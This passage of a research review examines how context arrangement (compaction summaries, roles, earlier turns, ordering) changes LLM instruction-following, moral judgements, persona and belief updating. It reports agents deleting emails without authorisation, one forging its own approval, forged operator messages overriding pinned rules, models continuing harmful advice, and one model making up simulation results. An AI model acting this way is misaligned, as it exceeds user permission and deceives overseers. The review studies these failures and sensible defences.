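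Chen's rules averaged about 47 tokens, which would fit easily in most summaries, so the theorem does not explain why summaries lose a single rule. A summariser that leaves one out has used the space for other content, so harness builders can prevent this kind of loss.

### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to keep the user's standing instructions, but this only partly works. When Wang and colleagues added such a request to Anthropic's prompt, retention in chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. Users can help by marking an instruction as important, which raised retention from 9% to 22% in one tool-use test. Repeating the instruction also helps, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

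Restating the instruction after compaction ensures the model receives it. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after the summary reduced unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 in 100 continuations. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

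Pinning automates this. The harness stores the rule outside the message history and inserts it word for word after every compaction. In Chen's main test, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models. In a test with three models, pinning did not make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as purchases below the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in its original place in the full history.

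Pinning requires the harness to identify the rule and quote it, so it can't protect an expectation that nobody has stated. The model also still has to weigh a pinned rule against other text. When a later message claimed to be an update from the operator, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of sessions. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rule lowered this only to 10%. As with forged source labels, the model can't verify who wrote the text, so Chen proposes sending real updates through a channel outside the context.

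A harness can use a second model to find the instructions. In Wang and colleagues' version, Qwen3.5-9B reads each user message as it arrives and adds any standing instructions to a separate list, which the harness places after the summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Compliance was also much higher than with the full history, probably because the list is at the end of the context, where models follow instructions more reliably.

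This extractor looks for new instructions only in user messages, so it would miss a company rule in a retrieved document, which is one of the cases where Chen found decay. Wang and colleagues describe how the extractor adds instructions to its list but not how it removes them. If the kettle customer later said the assistant no longer needed to wait for her confirmation, the old instruction could stay on the list.

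The harness can enforce some rules without relying on the model's context. Claude Code lets users set up hooks, programs that run automatically at certain points, and compaction does not affect them. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool worked without approval. If the harness had required the user to approve each deletion, the model could not have deleted anything without permission, even after a summary lost the instruction. But this works only for rules that a program can check, such as a ban on deleting files, and not for an instruction to keep explanations tactful.

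## Effects on moral judgement, prohibitions and character

Most of the tests so far had a right answer or a rule that a program could check. A moral judgement usually has neither, so researchers can't count errors. They can still test whether the judgement changes when the same facts are arranged differently.

### Two patients and one treatment

Gibson and colleagues tested this with two patients competing for treatment. Each would gain about 20 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health) if treatment succeeded. Person A had an 85% chance of success and Person B had 82.5%, an expected difference of half a quality-adjusted life year. In another version, Person B's chance was 78.75%. The model had to decide either who went first or who got the last treatment slot, and the system prompt told it to focus on clinical considerations.

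The added social information was one of eight contrasts, including income, ethnic background, age and sex. One example was "Person A has no dependents. Person B is a primary caregiver." The model received this information either after its own first answer or in a new call without that answer.

When its first answer was in the context, GPT-5-mini recommended Person B 81 percentage points more often if B was the caregiver, and 64 points more often if B had a lower income. In a new call, both increases were 2.5 points. The larger figures average over all versions of the case, while the smaller figures cover only the low-stakes version with the narrow gap. GPT-5-mini's recommendations were easiest to change in that version, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show an even larger difference.

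The two ways of adding the sentence gave significantly different shifts in 16 of 32 comparisons (four models, eight contrasts each). The shift towards Person B was larger with the earlier answer in 11 of the 16 and smaller in five. Four of those five came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which tended to stick to its earlier answer, much as Qwen3.5-27B did in Ni's experiment.

The models' answers did not shift reliably when the researchers repeated the case word for word, stated that there was no new clinical information, or added that one patient had an odd case number and the other an even one, so being asked twice does not by itself explain the changes. When the researchers gave Person A the favourable description instead, GPT-5-mini's answers shifted towards Person A in all 32 conditions, and the other models' answers did so in 13 to 23.

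Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models read too much into the second request. If someone repeats a question and adds one fact, the fact is presumably meant to matter. Loaded wording strengthened the effect. GPT-5-mini switched to B in 68% of its answers when the sentence described Person B's background as lower-income, and in 94% when it used "disadvantaged" instead. But this explanation doesn't account for DeepSeek's results, and the system prompt had asked for clinical reasons only.

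Some newer models may not behave this way. In small checks on the caregiver and income contrasts, the answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not change.

### Harmful advice in the history

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless financial advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In-context emergent misalignment is the same effect without training. The model reads a few bad answers in its context and then gives harmful answers on other subjects.

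Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by a question that was usually about something else. About 31% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies were misaligned when the advice appeared as example answers followed by a space for the model's own, compared with fewer than 1% when the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents. One question was about loneliness after moving abroad. After the example answers, the model recommended cutting off existing friends and family to force adaptation, whereas after the excerpts it suggested learning the language gradually and meeting people.

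The researchers then put the advice either in the model's own earlier turns or in tool results. The final message either only asked the new question, neutrally, or also told the model to continue the earlier pattern, style, attitude and decision rule. The table shows the share of misaligned replies, out of 105 per cell.

| Model and advice | Own turns, neutral | Own turns, continue | Tool results, neutral | Tool results, continue |
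|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, money | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, money | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

When the request was neutral, both models answered almost the same whether or not they appeared to have given reckless advice earlier. When instructed to continue, Gemini followed the pattern regardless of who had written it, while Grok followed it only when the advice was in its own turns. The difference for Grok is large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because the analysis treats the 35 questions as only seven independent groups.

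Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain these results, since a model that obeys an instruction to continue a harmful pattern will produce harm. In a related test on Gemini, the same kind of instruction produced no misaligned replies when the earlier advice was safe. But the example answers raised the rate of misaligned replies even without an explicit instruction, so the layout of a prompt can imply that the model should continue in the same way.

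The rates may be too low. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the replies, and a human who checked a sample found misaligned replies it had missed among those the instruction had prompted. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. For Gemini, a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence cut the rate from between 40% and 56% to zero.

### A user's identity in the system or user prompt

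Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters where a model learns who it is talking to. They gave six models from 2024 the user's identity, such as Christian, socialist or deaf, in either the system prompt or the user message. Each model then described 50 demographic groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group described, they took the range of scores across users,

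range = highest negative score − lowest negative score,

and averaged it over all groups. The average range was larger with the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no difference.

However, the two versions contained different text. The user message contained only "I am" followed by the identity. The system prompt gave the user's identity and an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction could account for the whole result. In one example of the difference, Claude told a socialist that centrists protect an unequal status quo when the identity was in the system prompt, but gave a neutral description when it was in the user message.

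The same problem affects the second experiment, in which models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. For five of the six models, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity than stating it in the user message did. In one transplant case, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a Black user in imitation slang and changed the ranking. The instruction to stay true to an identity might well cause such changes, whichever message contains it. Isolating the effect of placement would require putting the same instruction in the user message.

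### Prohibitions that weaken while still in the context

A summary can delete a rule, but a model may also stop following a rule that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models investigate a simulated server fault under eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules. The table shows how often the report complied, with 30 trials per cell.

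| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3: include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B: no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B: end with a fixed tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 33% |
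| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions weaken and requirements persist. The table supports this for some rules in some models. However, the models mostly obeyed other prohibitions, such as those on the word "however" and on the first person, and Qwen often broke a requirement from the start. Gamage tested twelve models but recorded results for each rule for only these four.

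Gamage attributes the decline to attention spread over a longer context, but did not measure attention. The models may also be imitating their own earlier replies, which give them examples of following the incident-number rule and of breaking the rule against bullet points. A test that replaced those replies with compliant ones would help separate the two causes.

Gamage also argues that the same decline would affect security rules such as "never reveal credentials", because they too are prohibitions, but this is untested. In Chen's study of compaction, no model broke a rule about actions, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, while it had the full history. Gamage's rules came from a file the model read at turn 2, so the results don't show that prohibitions in a system prompt weaken at the same rate.

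### Drift of an assigned or default character

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from the character it was given or trained to have. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists two proposed causes: the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows, and training rewards replies that suit the other speaker.

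Current models often hold an instruction for longer. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one lasting instruction each, such as a persona, a format or a length limit. A reply passed only if it followed the instruction and answered the latest request. The average pass rate was 91% at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 62%, but it was already at 64% at turn 3, so most of its failures were not due to drift. The paper gives two averages for personas, 89.7% and 95.2%, so its comparison between kinds of instruction is uncertain.

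In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the instruction when asked in a separate copy of the conversation, so it had the information but failed to apply it. Most of the persona failures followed emotionally charged user messages. By contrast, *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that compliance declined over a conversation even with a single instruction, and fell by an average of 27% when instructions were added or replaced at random.

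Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied the default assistant character in 57 real coding sessions. They copied a session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A judge scored the answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for a reserved answer such as "I don't have preferences". They define drift as

drift = score after filler text − score after the real session,

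where the filler has the same length and division into turns. In one long session given to 23 models, 17 drifted by at least 0.3 points. An extension in September 2026 found a drift of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

The measured size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average over all sessions was 0.165 with the main judge, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. The drift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. This pattern is more informative than the size, because it doesn't fit a system prompt that slowly loses influence. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects. Answers about the model's identity stayed almost unchanged, so the drift was in its manner and its willingness to express a preference.

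*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the subject of the conversation also affects how far a model's internal vectors move from those typical of the assistant character. They moved furthest in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed within the usual range during coding and writing. This is compatible with the results of Ding and colleagues, because a model can answer a personal question more freely and still represent itself as an assistant.

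### Whether the model has a stable disposition

These results may mean that a model has no stable disposition and takes on whatever character the context suggests. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites an argument for this view: developers never fully defined the assistant, so the model fills in the character from patterns in its training data. Alternatively, the model may have a stable disposition and respond to cues that people would also heed.

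A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show whether a model has a stable disposition. A patient doctor may be brisk in an emergency and still have a patient disposition. The evidence against a stable disposition is behaviour that changes when nothing relevant has changed.

Several findings favour the view that models respond to meaningful cues. In the medical cases, a caregiver's duties changed the answers, but whether the case number was odd or even did not. Gemini responded differently to reckless advice when it was presented as an example to follow than when it was presented as a document to consult, and Grok distinguished its own record from a tool's. Neumann and colleagues' results also fit this view if the extra instruction explains them. Responding to a meaningful cue doesn't make the behaviour acceptable, since a person who gives dangerous advice because someone asked for more of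 the same is also at fault.

Other findings are harder to explain this way. Two models increasingly ignored a ban on bullet points that nobody had withdrawn, and most of the failures in Zhu and Yuan's test involved rules that the model could still state. Slipping back into a habit despite knowing the rule is not a response to a relevant cue, though people do it too. Shuffled text from a coding session is not a good reason to answer a personal question differently. In the medical cases, the patients' claims were the same whether or not the model had answered before, although a person might also read something into being asked twice.

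The evidence supports different interpretations for different models and kinds of behaviour. Gemma followed the formatting rules almost perfectly, while Mistral gradually stopped following them. GPT-5.5 did not take up the reckless advice in Liu and colleagues' tests, but its manner changed more than Claude Sonnet 5's after real coding sessions. A model that resists one kind of pressure from its context may therefore still yield to another.

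## How far the effects can be predicted

How well a harness builder can predict the effect of a change to the context depends on whether the effect has the same direction in other models, whether measurements on some questions predict its size on new ones, and whether simple cases, such as two conflicting instructions, predict what happens in more complicated ones.

### Whether the direction carries over

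Some effects had the same direction in every model tested. All 15 models in Laban and colleagues' main experiment did worse when a request was spread over several turns. In WHOWINS, the benchmark of conflicting instructions by Laddha and colleagues, all 26 combinations of model and thinking mode most often followed the first of two instructions in one message, and followed it less often when the two were in separate messages. All four models in Zhu and colleagues' test adopted a planted answer more often under "Instruction:" than under "Example:". More capable models tended to change their answers less when the order changed, although they were overconfident about how stable their answers were.

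Other effects reversed from one model to another. Moving writing rules from the system prompt to the user message helped one Qwen model and slightly hurt another. Neutralising a model's earlier replies raised the average score of four models and lowered DeepSeek's. In the medical cases, having its own first answer in the context made GPT-5-mini easier to sway and usually made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to sway. In the Qwen models, across all types of task in WHOWINS, a policy that came first was 5 to 38 points less effective with the real system role than as labelled user text. In gpt-oss, it was 1 to 4 points more effective with the real role. This difference was small because gains on some types of task offset losses on others.

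The direction of the effect can also change within one model when the task changes. Kawada and Kellis found that, in arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B adopted a wrong value more readily from a tool than from a user. This preference reversed when the analysis also included word problems, systems of equations and logic puzzles. Position alone also does not show which parts of a context matter, since a reply's distance from the end did not predict whether editing it would help.

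In these tests, the effects of splitting a message or request carried over better across models and tasks than the effects of roles or earlier replies. To predict the effects of roles or earlier replies, a builder has little choice but to test the application's model on the kind of task it will handle.

### A law for proposed answers

Kawada and Kellis have the most precise forecast of size, though only for contexts that contain a proposed answer. Before the model sees the proposal, it gives each possible answer y a probability q(y). Afterwards, according to their law, the probability is

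p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) · exp(φ(y)),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The exponent 1 + a is the weight the model gives to its original preferences. φ is the push from the new evidence, which the law sets to zero for every answer except the proposed one.

Suppose a model originally gives the planted answer a probability of 0.05 and its own answer 0.6, and the push is 3. The push multiplies the odds of the planted answer by e³, or about 20. With a weight of one on the original odds, the new odds are 20 × (0.05/0.6), or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of the planted answer. With a weight of 0.4, they are 20 × (0.05/0.6)^0.4, or about 7.4 to 1. The push is the same in both cases, but the lower weight reduces the effect of the model's original preference for its own answer.

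A weight of one is rational because Bayes' rule only multiplies the original odds by a factor that depends on the source. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 69% of the time and spreads its errors evenly would justify a factor of 20, so a push of 3 could be reasonable, but a weight of 0.4 would still be a mistake.

A single planted answer cannot test the law, because some value of the weight φ would fit any result. A test requires one value of φ to fit many planted answers to the same question. Kawada and Kellis computed the probability the model assigned to each wrong answer before showing it, then measured how the odds changed. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship was close to a straight line in all nine models that did arithmetic. The slope, which is φ, was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model underweighted its original preferences.

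The weight also depended on who proposed the answer, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 for a user and from 0.00 to 0.44 for a tool. For Gemma-4-E4B it was 0.60 with a user's proposal and zero with a tool's, so the model's original preferences had no influence on how readily it adopted a value proposed by a tool. The tool label therefore adds a push and also reduces the weight of what the model would otherwise have answered.

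The full study included more than ten million trials with twelve models and eight kinds of problem. Across 51 combinations of model and problem outside the main arithmetic test, the weight ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.64 on arithmetic but 0.17 on logic puzzles. The weight on one kind of problem is therefore a poor predictor of the weight on another, even for the same model.

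### What the law forecasts, and where it stops

The law implies that a model is most likely to adopt a wrong answer it already finds plausible. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when someone proposed it, but comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. Tests that plant random errors can therefore underestimate the harm from a source that makes the same mistakes as the model. Adoption rates are also hard to compare between studies that choose wrong answers differently. Ni planted the wrong option the model was most likely to choose, while Zhu and colleagues planted a random one.

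Kawada and Kellis also used the law to forecast how reliable a source must be before showing its answers improves accuracy. The threshold is

r* = (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋),

where G is the model's accuracy without a proposal, P₊ is its accuracy with a right one, and P₋ is its accuracy with a wrong one. If these are 60%, 95% and 20%, the source has to be right more than 53% of the time.

The law was fitted only to other kinds of wrong answer, then used to predict the threshold for "near misses", which are wrong values close to the right one. In six of nine models, the predictions were within 0.06 of the directly measured thresholds. These are real forecasts, but for a new kind of error in arithmetic, not a new kind of task.

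The threshold rises with the model's ability on a problem. On problems that models could almost never solve alone, near misses raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because a nearly right value gives some guidance. On problems where unaided accuracy was 76%, near misses lowered it to 22%. An average over easy and hard problems could hide both effects.

The law is less accurate for answers other than the proposed one. Some of the push spreads to neighbouring values, and the proposed answer received only 31% to 60% of the total push. Measuring the weight also requires answer probabilities, which some providers do not make available. Predicting the strength of the push from an untested label requires first measuring φ for that label or estimating it from similar ones.

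### From pairs to larger conflicts

Instructions in WHOWINS come from up to five sources. Testing every combination of sources in every order takes many runs, so it would help if the results for pairs could predict the results for larger combinations.

Luce's choice rule, from the psychology of choice, makes such forecasts possible. It gives each option i a strength v_i, and the probability of choosing it from a set S is

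P(i in S) = v_i / Σ v_j,

where the sum runs over all options in S. If three instructions have strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the strongest beats the middle one in 3/5 of pairs and the weakest in 3/4. When all three conflict, it wins 3/6, or half the time. The odds between the two strongest remain 3 to 2 whether or not the weakest is present.

That last property is an assumption, and pairs alone cannot show whether it holds. Laddha and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models whose rankings of instructions A, B and C vary from reply to reply.

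| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, then B, then C | 50% | 20% |
| Ranks B, then A, then C | 20% | 50% |
| Ranks C, then B, then A | 30% | 0% |
| Ranks C, then A, then B | 0% | 30% |
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| Winner of all three: A / B / C | 50% / 20% / 30% | 20% / 50% / 30% |

The two models give identical results for every pair, but when all three conflict, A wins most often in one model and B in the other. Luce's rule gives strengths of 7, 7 and 3, and so predicts win rates of 41%, 41% and 18%, which are wrong for both models. Collecting more pairwise results would not help, because they are the same for both models.

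Laddha and colleagues therefore fitted three forecasting models to the WHOWINS pairs and compared their forecasts with the outcomes of real three-way and five-way conflicts. The position fit uses only the order of the instructions. The task-aware fit also uses whether each instruction comes before or after the task. The seats fit uses order and a separate strength for each of the five sources, which makes it a version of Luce's rule.

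They scored each forecast by the average logarithm of the probability it had given to what happened. To put the scores on a common scale, they calculated

share of gap = (forecast − guess) / (reference − guess),

where "guess" is the score for treating all options as equally likely. "Reference" is the score for knowing how often each source won in each combination and order, ignoring where the task was. For Qwen3-14B without thinking, the position fit scored −1.176, guessing −1.606 and the reference −0.910, so order alone closed 62% of the gap. The last column of the table counts the combinations of model and thinking mode in which source strengths reliably improved on order alone.

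| Family | Position fit: share of gap | Task-aware fit: share of gap | Source strengths helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 50–62% | 60–76% | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5–50% | 19–62% | 10 of 14 |
| gpt-oss | 1–27% | 6–32% | 2 of 2 |

Knowing the task's position improved the forecast in all 26 combinations. Laddha and colleagues had found this pattern on Qwen 3 and applied the fit unchanged to the other families, so the result is good evidence that the pattern carries over. The size of the improvement does not carry over, and ranged from 0.012 to 0.113 on the logarithmic scale. This means that the forecast gave about 1% to 12% more probability to what happened, as a geometric average.

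Source strengths improved the forecast most in Qwen3.5-27B with thinking, by 0.139, or about 15% more probability. They made the forecast reliably worse in three of the Qwen 3 combinations. Order is a fairly good guide to larger conflicts in Qwen 3, but in gpt-oss even the task-aware fit closed less than a third of the gap.

These forecasts give probabilities and often cannot predict the winner of a particular conflict. Even the reference predicted the winner correctly in only 44% to 70% of replies, because the outcome also varied with the scenario, where the task was placed, and chance.

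In another test, several sources asked for the same option while others asked for a different one. The seats fit predicted that the larger group would win in 68% to 69% of the replies that followed one side or the other. The actual rates were 66% to 75%. This is a weak test because the fit predicted almost the same rate for every model.

### Two pieces of evidence in succession

Kawada and Kellis extended their law from one proposed answer to two messages. If the second message acts on the preferences that the first has left behind, the result is

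p(y) ∝ q(y)^((1+a)²) · exp((1+a)φ₁(y) + φ₂(y)).

Suppose a model initially finds two answers equally likely, then reads two messages that each shift the log-odds by 3 towards a different answer. If the earlier message has a weight of 0.4, its shift shrinks to 1.2 while the later one stays at 3. The model then favours the later answer by e^1.8, or about 6 to 1. Swapping the messages makes it favour the other answer by the same odds. If the weight is 1, the shifts cancel and order makes no difference.

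The test used 300 arithmetic problems per model. Later messages had more influence, as the formula predicted, but the effect was smaller than predicted. For each unit of difference between the two pushes, reversing the order changed the log-odds by 0.08 to 0.44, whereas the single-message results implied a change of 0.47 to 0.91.

A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, as the formula also predicts. Most models discounted exact repeats much more heavily than the formula implies. That discount is not universal, since repeating a table shifted choices by about 30 points in Schuster and colleagues' tests.

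### Exchangeable evidence as a standard

Order effects are easiest to call mistakes when the evidence is exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally probable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a drug trial that records whether each of 100 patients still has a headache after four hours. The order of the patients contains no information about the drug.

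A Bayesian's final belief does not depend on the order of such evidence, because each observation multiplies the odds. If one result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 4 and another halves them, the odds double in either order. Conversely, de Finetti's theorem shows that, under mild conditions, any system that treats a sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who is uncertain about some hidden quantity, such as the drug's success rate.

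Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of exchangeability instead of shuffling the evidence directly. After seeing n observations, a model should make the same forecast for the next one as for a later one:

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ).

If a Bayesian model generates further observations itself before making a forecast, the forecast should stay the same on average, because the model has learned nothing new. Older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were given 50 results from a simulated coin and continued the sequence. Over 25 further results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further results, deviations were more common. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test.

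Falck and colleagues conclude that these models are not Bayesian. The longer sequences are weaker evidence for this than they seem because small errors accumulate, as the researchers acknowledge. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error at each step, 22% of sequences of 25 results and 63% of sequences of 100 would contain at least one error.

A related invariance holds for text in theory, but training does not guarantee it. By the chain rule of probability, the total probability of a sentence is the same whether it is calculated from the first word to the last or in reverse. In *Backwards Compatible*, Luo and Love (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers with the tokens in normal, reversed or shuffled order. The forward models predicted text slightly better than the backward ones, and the shuffled models did much worse. Luo and Love attribute the differences to attention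 that favours certain positions.

### Newer tests, with and without reasoning

Reasoning can bring a model much closer to the Bayesian standard. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and gave models the exact probabilities needed to identify a protein from up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the program.

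In a harder version, the calculation required simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified this requirement but made up the results when it had no tool to run a simulation. When it could run Python code, its probabilities were close to the correct ones. Filbry and colleagues compared beliefs with the correct answer rather than across different orders, but a model that always calculates the correct answer must give the same answer in every order.

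Tests that move the evidence still find order effects. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that placed one piece of evidence at four different positions in a list of ten, with neutral text in the other positions. In four model versions, including Qwen3 with and without thinking, the evidence changed the stated belief more when it came first. Kawada and Kellis found that later messages counted for more. If neutral items acted like further messages, their two-message formula would predict the opposite of this result, so it may not apply to longer lists of evidence.

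*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that estimates an unknown curve from a few points. Given the same points, the Gaussian process always reached the same final estimate regardless of their order, while the language model's estimate depended on the order.

The order of questions can affect a stated belief. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models gave a starting probability, the strength of the evidence and a final probability. All 210 of Claude's final probabilities were 100% when it answered in one order, but the median was 95% in another. GPT-4o also showed a larger order effect than the human participants.

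Fine-tuning may remove order effects in a narrow task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) used probes to read beliefs from the vectors of two fine-tuned models. Reordering the evidence did not significantly change how far those beliefs were from the correct ones. A small effect could have gone undetected, and the test measured internal beliefs in one task rather than answers in general.

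### When the order is part of the evidence

Exchangeability is a fair standard only if the order contains no information. The designers of a drug trial can ensure this, but the harness behind a conversation usually cannot. If models read an instruction after the task as a correction, as Laddha and colleagues suggest, the advantage of later instructions partly reflects a reasonable inference about what the user wants. A forecast that treats all orders as equivalent would fail to predict that advantage.

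A model that reads three independent reviews of a kettle should reach the same judgement whatever their order. But if a customer with 30 days to return the kettle first says she bought it on 2 May and then corrects this to 12 May, the deadline is 11 June. If she says 12 May first and then corrects it to 2 May, the deadline is 1 June, so a model that gave the same answer in both cases would be wrong in one of them.
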